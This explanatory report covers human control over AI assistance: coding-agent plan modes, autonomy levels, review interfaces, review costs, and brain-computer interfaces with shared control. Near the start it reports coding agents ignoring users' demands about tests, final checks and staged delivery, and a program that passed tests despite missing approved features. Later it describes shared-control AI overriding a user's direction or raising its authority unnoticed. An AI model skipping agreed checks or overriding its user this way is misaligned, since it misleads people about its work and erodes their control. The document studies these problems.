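With Waypoint, users spent about ten more minutes than in ordinary plan mode and got almost three times as many of their own demands into the result. But agents ignored seven demands in ordinary plan mode, six of them about tests, final checks or delivery in stages, while the two they ignored with Waypoint were both about the software itself. Waypoint seems to have helped mainly because people asked for more and agents did the checking they had agreed to do.

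All 32 finished programs passed the researchers' tests of the basic task, but one lacked the web and mobile features in its approved plan. An agent can therefore pass these tests without following all of a person's choices.

### Questions from the agent

If an agent asks about a doubtful choice, people don't have to spot it themselves when reviewing a plan. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a design in which an agent that finds an unresolved choice with real consequences must ask about it before doing any work that depends on the answer. An agent building the bakery's ordering page would have to ask about cancellations before writing the code for them, but it could set up the product list in the meantime.

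In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a plan mode for spreadsheets in which the agent asks users questions. The 24 participants built a budget or schedule, or used data to pick a holiday or film. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and 44% of the requirements they stated came from those answers. Only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan, so people seem much more willing to answer a question than to look for faults in a plan.

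People took an average of 10.4 minutes with plan mode and 8.8 minutes without it. To limit the burden, the agent never repeated a question the user had skipped. If it needed an answer, it made an assumption and included it in the plan, where the user could still change it.

### Undo and staged release

Undo lets people correct a choice after seeing the result, so they don't have to foresee every problem. But it works only for actions the agent can reverse. An agent can restore a bakery's old website, but it can't unsend an email that promised 400 customers free cancellation.

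Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 35 of them, restoring the agents' own state to the point just before the mistake would have been enough. In 56, the mistake was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. The typical mistake happened about a fifth of the way through a run and became visible much later, so going back would also have discarded most of the work.

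Staged release limits the damage by trying out a change on a small scale first. It delays the full release, though, and a small first stage can easily miss a fault. Suppose the ordering page mishandles one order in 50. If the baker opens it for 20 orders, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With 150 orders it is about 95%, but somebody still has to notice the bad order.

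People may not use an option to carry out a plan in stages. Kumar and colleagues included a button that carried out only the first few steps of a plan, and 6 of the 24 participants used it.

### Choosing how much autonomy to give

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. The user has the least to do as an *approver* or *observer*.

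| User's role | How the work is divided | On the bakery's website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request | The baker designs the page and asks for one button |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The baker writes the cancellation rules while the agent builds the payment page |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences | The agent asks how late customers can cancel |
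| Approver | The agent asks only in specified risky situations | The agent asks before it refunds a payment |
| Observer | The agent acts, and the user can only monitor it | The baker reads a list of changes |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers should choose the level independently of the agent's ability, since even a very capable agent can consult its user before each step. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses their proposed levels to rate the risks of agents. However, Feng and colleagues did not test whether users have more effective control at the lower levels.

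Developers can also let users choose how closely they review the AI's work, and a single setting for every task is probably too crude. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the automated check for all his coding but returns to manual review when Claude's work affects other teams. This lets him focus on mistakes that other people would have to deal with.

Users can also give up more control through settings than they realise. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the AI do almost anything.

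### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing is meant to reduce automation bias by making people think about a problem before they can accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three versions with 199 people, who had to identify which ingredient in a meal had the most carbohydrates. One version made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third made them click a button to see it. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time.

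| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow bad advice, but on questions the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. It barely changed their overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, so they seem to have rejected some good advice too. People also found the system more complex with forcing.

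Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

A bank might still want its officers to decide before they see the software's score, because it could then measure how often the score changes their minds, which it can't learn from an override rate. But officers who know a score is coming may not put much effort into their first answer.

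### Adjustable and coarse scores

A bank could instead let officers adjust the score. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and that they made better forecasts as a result. Their willingness depended little on how much they could modify the forecasts.

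Effective control depends heavily on the size of the adjustment people can make. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with an estimated default risk above 10%, and officers may change the estimate by up to 2 percentage points. An officer who learns about the roadworks can approve the baker, whose estimated risk is 12%. If it were 13%, the officer could not approve the baker, however good the explanation.

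Interfaces can also show less detail. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 149 loan specialists decide on real past applications with different kinds of AI help.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| The application only | 68% |
| Also the AI's exact estimate of the chance of repayment | 70% |
| Also whether that estimate was above 50% | 74% |
| Also whether it was above 30% | 69% |
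| Also whether it was above 70% | 67% |

Less information can help when a specialist is too cautious. Such a specialist might refuse an applicant with a 55% chance of repayment, although approving would be the better bet. The message "above 50%" puts that applicant in the same group as people with a 90% chance, so the specialist is more likely to approve. The message also saved about 3 seconds per application compared with the exact figure. But the benefit depended on the threshold, and the two badly chosen thresholds did no better than showing the application alone.

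The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, and the specialists had no useful information that it lacked, so the coarse message improved their decisions by making them follow the AI more. This also reduced their effective control. The same message could do harm when officers have relevant information that the AI lacks. An officer who knows about the roadworks can reasonably overrule a 12% risk of default, but perhaps not a 40% risk, and "above 10%" hides the difference.

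### Linking claims to evidence

Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Across five studies cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without AI. Links to evidence can make checking easy enough.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on debt cases in Los Angeles. In a default judgment, a court typically rules for the lender because the borrower never responded, so nobody on the borrower's side points out mistakes. Court staff have about four minutes on average to check more than a dozen requirements in a file of roughly 55 pages.

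The AI assistant first copies relevant quotes and tables from a file, and the software confirms that they appear there. The assistant then recommends whether the case meets each requirement and links its reasons to those passages. In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the assistant. Those with it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (a relative gain of 6.0%) and 25.9% faster per requirement on average. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that people without it would have avoided.

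The largest gains came where reviewers had to search many pages for a fact. For example, they made 62% fewer errors about how much the borrower owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. A link is less useful when something is missing from the file. Only six reviews involved a case that lacked proof of who had owned the debt, and both groups missed the problem in half of them.

The students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, which court staff don't have. The assistant might help hurried staff more, but they might also check fewer of its links.

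### Alternatives and direct manipulation

In creative work, an interface can offer several versions at once. This gives a creator a real choice only if the versions differ in something the creator cares about, such as the reason each gives for swimming pools closing.

Alternatives also take time to compare. At 200 words a minute, reading four 800-word drafts takes 16 minutes, while reading four 50-word summaries takes one. A tool can therefore offer more choice for the same effort by showing summaries of the alternatives before it writes the full text.

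Direct manipulation lets people make a change themselves instead of describing it, for example by dragging the caretaker to the left of the gate. It suits layout and movement, as in the film-makers' map tool, but seems less useful for text that people can comment on. Developers using Waypoint left 56 comments on plans and edited the plans directly only twice.

### What review costs

Organisations can measure how much human review an AI system needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 16 AI systems that answered questions about patients' records, such as whether someone had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer, and answers below a chosen confidence level would go to a clinician.

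GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. For the model and human reviewers together to reach a target of 76%, humans had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was better at giving low confidence to its wrong answers. If each review cost €20, the reviews needed for 1,000 cases would cost €7,840 with GPT-5.4 and €5,920 with Sonnet 5.

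Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, but no clinicians took part. Under that assumption, the AI and reviewers together would be right an estimated 85.6% of the time with Sonnet 5 and 82.8% with GPT-5.4. Both figures are well above the target because the method includes a safety margin and each system uses only certain confidence levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to a clinician.

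An organisation can pay for review and get worse results if the reviewers are less accurate than expected. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated an AI system that was right 92.7% of the time without review. Accuracy fell to 91.3% when some cases went to reviewers who were right 90% of the time, and rose to 93.6% when the reviewers were right 95% of the time.

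### Control and the feeling of control

People's opinions of a design are a poor guide to how much control it gives them. Kumar and colleagues found that participants preferred plan mode on almost every question, including how well they could steer the agent. Fourteen of the 24 praised being able to edit the plan directly, but only two did. With or without plan mode, participants produced similar spreadsheets and stated about as many new requirements. Plan mode mostly let them state those requirements earlier. Stating them earlier matters little for a household budget that takes seconds to change, but could matter a lot for a payment system.

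Waypoint increased both developers' feeling of control and their effective control. They rated their control at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for ordinary plan mode, and agents met more of their demands. Fifteen of the 16 developers said it helped them better understand what the agent would do, but their scores on a quiz about the plan and the code didn't clearly improve.

People may not prefer the design that helps them most. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. A design that made them examine the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort, but they thought "what if" prompts were more helpful. In the experiment with meals, people who trusted or liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong.

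The evidence for increased effective control is strongest for Waypoint, because Felder and colleagues traced people's demands into the finished work. Cognitive forcing and links to evidence also helped people reject wrong answers, though neither did so reliably. Letting people make a tiny adjustment probably increases their feeling of control more than their actual control, since they valued the option almost regardless of how much they could change.

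## How much control does a brain-computer interface user keep when AI assists?

When people approve a plan or drag a figure across a picture, the software receives their exact command. A brain-computer interface, which turns brain activity into text or movement, first has to estimate the command. AI can improve that estimate, but it can also replace what the user wanted with what people usually want.

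### From brain signal to action

Every brain-computer interface has sensors that record brain activity and a decoder that translates the recording into commands for a device. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one that a man with ALS has used at home for nearly two years. The disease has paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and language models turn the sounds into words. Other decoders turn imagined hand movements into cursor movements and clicks.

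A cap of electrodes avoids surgery, but the signals it records from outside the skull, known as EEG, are much noisier. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) had 30 people choose between a left and a right option by imagining movements. In offline tests, the decoder identified the intended side 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

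Nobody could steer a robotic arm safely with signals like that, so designers let AI help. One approach leaves planning decisions to the user and most execution decisions to the machine. In *Concurrent control of natural and robotic limbs through a tactile-encoded brain-computer interface*, a participant directed one robotic arm to pick up a cup, a second to drop a straw into it, and the first to put the cup back, while the machine computed the movements.

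### When the device moves against the user

The other approach is shared control, which combines the user's command and the machine's command into one action. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give a common formula:

action = (1 − α) × user's command + α × AI's command.

The weight α runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the machine does. Suppose a user steers a robotic arm left (−1) towards a glass of water, but the AI wrongly infers that they want the cup on the right (+1). If α is 0.6, the action is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (+1) = +0.2, so the arm moves slowly to the right.

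If the user steered right too, the action would be +1. The user's steering therefore changes how fast the arm moves right but can't make it move left. The user supplies 40% of the command but has no control over the direction, so 1 − α is a poor measure of effective control.

The same weight can also protect the user from decoding errors. If the AI correctly infers "left" but the decoder misreads the user's signal as "right", the action is 0.4 × (+1) + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, and the arm still goes left. Whether a high α helps depends on whether the decoder or the AI's guess about the goal is wrong more often.

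Many systems make that guess by assigning a probability to each possible goal and updating it with every new signal. Suppose the glass and the cup are equally likely at first, and the decoder reads the direction correctly 60% of the time. One "left" reading makes the glass 60% likely. If the decoder's errors are independent, three in a row make it about 77% likely, and five about 88%.

The system can then raise α as it grows more confident or as the arm nears an obstacle. But a user who changes their mind after five "left" readings needs five "right" readings to make the two goals equally likely again, and in the meantime the AI steers the arm toward the wrong goal. The calculation also assumes that the user wants one of the listed objects, and it can't distinguish someone who wants to push the glass away from someone who wants to drink from it.

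### The UCLA copilot

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a test of an AI "copilot" for EEG users. A team led by Jonathan Kao at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that year. Of the four participants, three had no motor impairment and one was paralysed from the waist down. They moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions. The copilot inferred their goals from the decoded movements and a camera view of the scene.

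All four participants were faster with the copilot. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the copilot made the paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast at hitting targets and the others 2.1 times as fast. The paralysed participant couldn't complete the block task alone, but with help he succeeded 93% of the time and took about six and a half minutes.

Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who wasn't involved, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that its tasks weren't designed to resemble daily life. He also says the copilot helps without taking control away from the user. The gains in speed can't establish that, because a copilot that ignored the user and moved blocks by itself might be even faster. A better test would replace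 the brain signal with random noise and measure how often the copilot still reached the user's intended target.

### How a language model can change a sentence

Speech decoders have a similar problem. They often can't identify every sound, so they list candidate sentences and give each two scores. One score measures how well the sentence fits the brain signal. The other comes from a language model and measures how likely the sentence is in ordinary language. Both are logarithms of probabilities, so they are negative, and scores closer to zero are better. The decoder picks the sentence with the best total:

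total = signal score + weight × language score.

Suppose a patient tries to tell a nurse "I'm not fine", and the weight on the language model is 0.5.

| Candidate | Signal score | Language score | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm not fine" | −10 | −9 | −10 − 4.5 = −14.5 |
| "I'm fine" | −11 | −6 | −11 − 3 = −14 |

The signal matches the right sentence, "I'm not fine", more closely, but the system outputs "I'm fine" because people say it so much more often. With any weight below one third, it would have output "I'm not fine".

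Giving the language model very little weight would produce more nonsense, so the best setting depends on signal quality. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026), which decodes words from signals recorded outside the skull, the language model helped most at half weight. The best weight fell as the system combined more brain responses. Better recordings should give users more control over their sentences, if designers adjust the weight to match.

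When recordings are weak, the language model can produce plausible sentences with hardly any contribution from the person wearing the sensors. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) reports that two systems scored 0.830 and 0.828 on a measure of how closely a decoded sentence matches the meaning of the real one. Their controls, which used noise, scored 0.819 and 0.825.

### Current error rates

Researchers usually report the word error rate, which *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) defines as the total number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. Dropping "not" from "I'm not fine" is one error in three words, or 33%. Dropping "very" from "I'm very tired" gives the same rate, though it changes the meaning far less.

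Implants now decode words very accurately when users read prompts from a screen. The man Card and colleagues studied reached 99.2% word accuracy. When he mouthed the words silently, which he found less tiring, accuracy was 96.5% at about 50 words per minute.

His results were worse when he chose his own words at home:

| His verdict on 183,060 sentences | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
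| Wrong at first, then corrected by him | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

These sentences averaged about 11 words. At 96.5% word accuracy, with errors scattered at random, about 68% of them should have been correct on the first try. So the decoder was probably less accurate at home than in the tests, as Card and colleagues acknowledge. The participant used an older decoder for most of the period, was sometimes tired, and often ran several sentences together. He also rated the sentences strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as a mistake.

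Some of the wrong sentences were fluent. For example, the user rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only "mostly correct". A listener might suspect an error in that sentence, but probably wouldn't if the wrong sentence were "I'm fine".

Many errors seem to happen when the system chooses between candidate sentences. *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (2026) used the same man's recordings with an earlier published decoder, which got about 8% of words wrong. The decoder's 100 candidates included the intended sentence 89% of the time, and always picking the best candidate would have cut the error rate to about 2.5%. So when two candidates with opposite meanings have nearly equal totals, the system could show both and let the user pick.

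### Choosing from whole replies

A system can also draft whole replies for the user to choose from. If a friend asks how the week went and the system offers four cheerful drafts, a user who had a terrible week has to reject all four to say so.

The slower a user's interface, the stronger their reason to accept drafts in words they didn't choose. The man with ALS averaged 56 words per minute with his implant, so a 20-word reply took him about 21 seconds. Reading four 20-word drafts at 200 words per minute would take 24 seconds, so they would save him no time, although they might save effort. With his previous head-controlled mouse, he typed 6.3 words per minute, and the same reply took over three minutes.

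As in creative work, it would help if the AI first offered short options, such as "good week", "bad week" and "something else", and wrote the full reply only after the user picked one.

### Performance or the sense of agency?

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) reports an experiment in which 24 people used a joystick to steer a robotic arm towards objects. As the researchers raised the level of assistance, α, the arm took shorter paths, but people felt less as if they were causing its movements. Participants could usually tell two levels apart when α differed by 0.2, but most couldn't when it differed by 0.1. A system that raised α in small steps might therefore take over gradually without the user noticing.

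Participants then set α themselves with a dial. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in just over half of the trials. This may not reflect what they wanted, because the dial started at 0.5 and participants did not move it in two-thirds of the trials.

Douglas and colleagues compared three ways to control robots in a simulated kitchen. Their 30 participants worked in pairs, and each pair had ten minutes to serve two meals with drinks.

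| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | "Full automation" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the user controls | Steering, objects and actions | Destinations, objects and actions | Choice of food and drink |
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average time to finish | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Average time spent on commands | 250 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |

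The third mode was still an assisted workflow, since the user chose the meal. Participants generally preferred it because it took the least effort. They reported a slightly stronger sense of agency with shared autonomy, but both this difference and the one between 12 and 10 successes could be due to chance.

The clearest result is that only two pairs managed to serve their meals with near-complete manual control. The others could steer every movement but had little control over whether they got dinner. Most pairs got what they had chosen when they gave up the steering.

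None of these participants had the disabilities that such robots are meant for. Collier and colleagues cite an older study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robotic arm for three weeks. Full autonomy took less effort, but at the end they were more satisfied with manual control. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* also cites work in which users wanted more control even though greater autonomy performed better. People who depend on others all day may value doing a task themselves more than volunteers without disabilities do.

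### Which tasks people want to keep

How much control people want also depends on what could go wrong. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to rank four kinds of household robot for different tasks. One robot was fully autonomous, one learned from the user's demonstrations, one was operated remotely by someone outside the household, and one was steered by the user.

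For watering plants and fetching the mail, most people preferred the autonomous robot or the one they had taught. They most often wanted to steer the robot themselves when it fed the dog or played a board game with their ill mother. For fetching medicine or making a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer and ranked the autonomous robot last.

Yang and colleagues also estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much sense of agency people would feel with each robot. The estimates were 3.4 for the robot people steered, 2.5 for the one they taught and 1.5 for the fully autonomous one. Teaching may have preserved some of the feeling of control because it is a planning decision that applies to every later task.

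The respondents were mostly young women at an American university who read descriptions of the robots and never used them. Their answers also depend on the assumption that they could steer well. A user whose signals the decoder reads correctly 59% of the time might be safer with a robot that fetches the right medicine by itself, provided the user can confirm which medicine it is.

### Confirmation, correction and an off switch

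A safeguard works best when it uses a different signal from the one that might be wrong. In the kitchen experiment, the chosen option turned blue before the robot acted, and the user could cancel it by clenching their jaw, which software detected with 96% accuracy. If the user cancelled, the system carried out the other option.

If users always noticed a wrong choice in time, the final choice would be right whenever the software read the jaw signal correctly, or 96% of the time. This would be true even if the brain decoder were no better than a coin toss, because the jaw signal would in effect determine the choice. Some people with advanced ALS can't clench their jaw and would need another reliable signal, such as their gaze.

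This cancel command also didn't work as an off switch. Rejecting one option triggered the other, so a user who wanted neither couldn't use it to stop the robot.

After the speech decoder produces each sentence, the man with ALS can use his eyes to correct the words, rate the result and choose whether the computer reads it aloud. If each rating took a full second, he spent about 51 hours rating sentences, out of more than 3,800 hours using the system. His ratings also affect later sentences, because the software trains the decoder on the sentences he confirms as correct.

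He can start and stop cursor control by looking at a button, but the speech decoder runs continuously in the background. Its "privacy mode" stops the system from saving data, but not from decoding speech. He also needs a carer to disconnect the hardware, so he can't fully switch the system off by himself.

Continuous decoding is a greater concern if it can pick up words users never meant to say. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, a 2025 study of four people with implants, demonstrated real-time decoding of imagined sentences. Decoders could also pick up some of what participants said to themselves while they counted or recalled a sequence. Inner speech and attempted speech produced very similar brain activity, but one feature of the signal distinguished them. A decoder can use such a difference to ignore inner speech.

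Another safeguard, reported in 2025 for people who want to use inner speech because attempting to talk is tiring, is a password that the user imagines to start decoding. The user controls when decoding begins, but a password alone doesn't prevent the system from decoding a private thought that comes a moment after the message. The user also needs an equally easy way to lock the system again.

### Who is the author of a predicted sentence?

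When the man with ALS has a sentence read aloud, the computer uses a synthetic voice modelled on how he sounded before the illness. Listeners can't tell from the voice which words his brain signals strongly supported and which depended more on a language model.

Most of these sentences still seem to be his, because he chose the words and tried to say them. Before the implant, he often relied on people who had learned to understand his speech. They also used context to guess at unclear words, and nobody would say his words were theirs. But an interpreter who is unsure can ask him, while a decoder that outputs only the best-scoring sentence doesn't show when another scored almost as high.

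If the decoder turns the user's "I'm not fine" into "I'm fine" and the computer reads it out before he can stop it, he isn't the author of that statement in any useful sense. If he sees the mistake and lets it pass because he is tired, he has approved the sentence, but it still doesn't express what he meant, which is what a nurse should care about.

When AI drafts whole replies, the user decides which one to send, but the software chooses the words. A user who picks "Yes, see you at six" has made the promise, and few people would care that software worded it. But wording is much of what people value in a love letter or a eulogy, so a user who picks the best of four drafts is more like someone choosing a greetings card than a writer.

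Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026) note in *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* that even subtle movement driven by a machine can change whether people feel an action was theirs. If a user steers a robotic arm left, but shared control sends it right and it knocks over a glass, it would make little sense to blame the user.

When a statement has serious consequences, such as consent to an operation, checking its meaning is safer than relying on one decoded sentence. A doctor could ask the question a second way, so that agreement requires "yes" the first time and "no" the second. If the language model favours "yes", the answers will conflict. The man's system also has a slower spelling mode, in which he attempts one letter at a time and could spell out "not".
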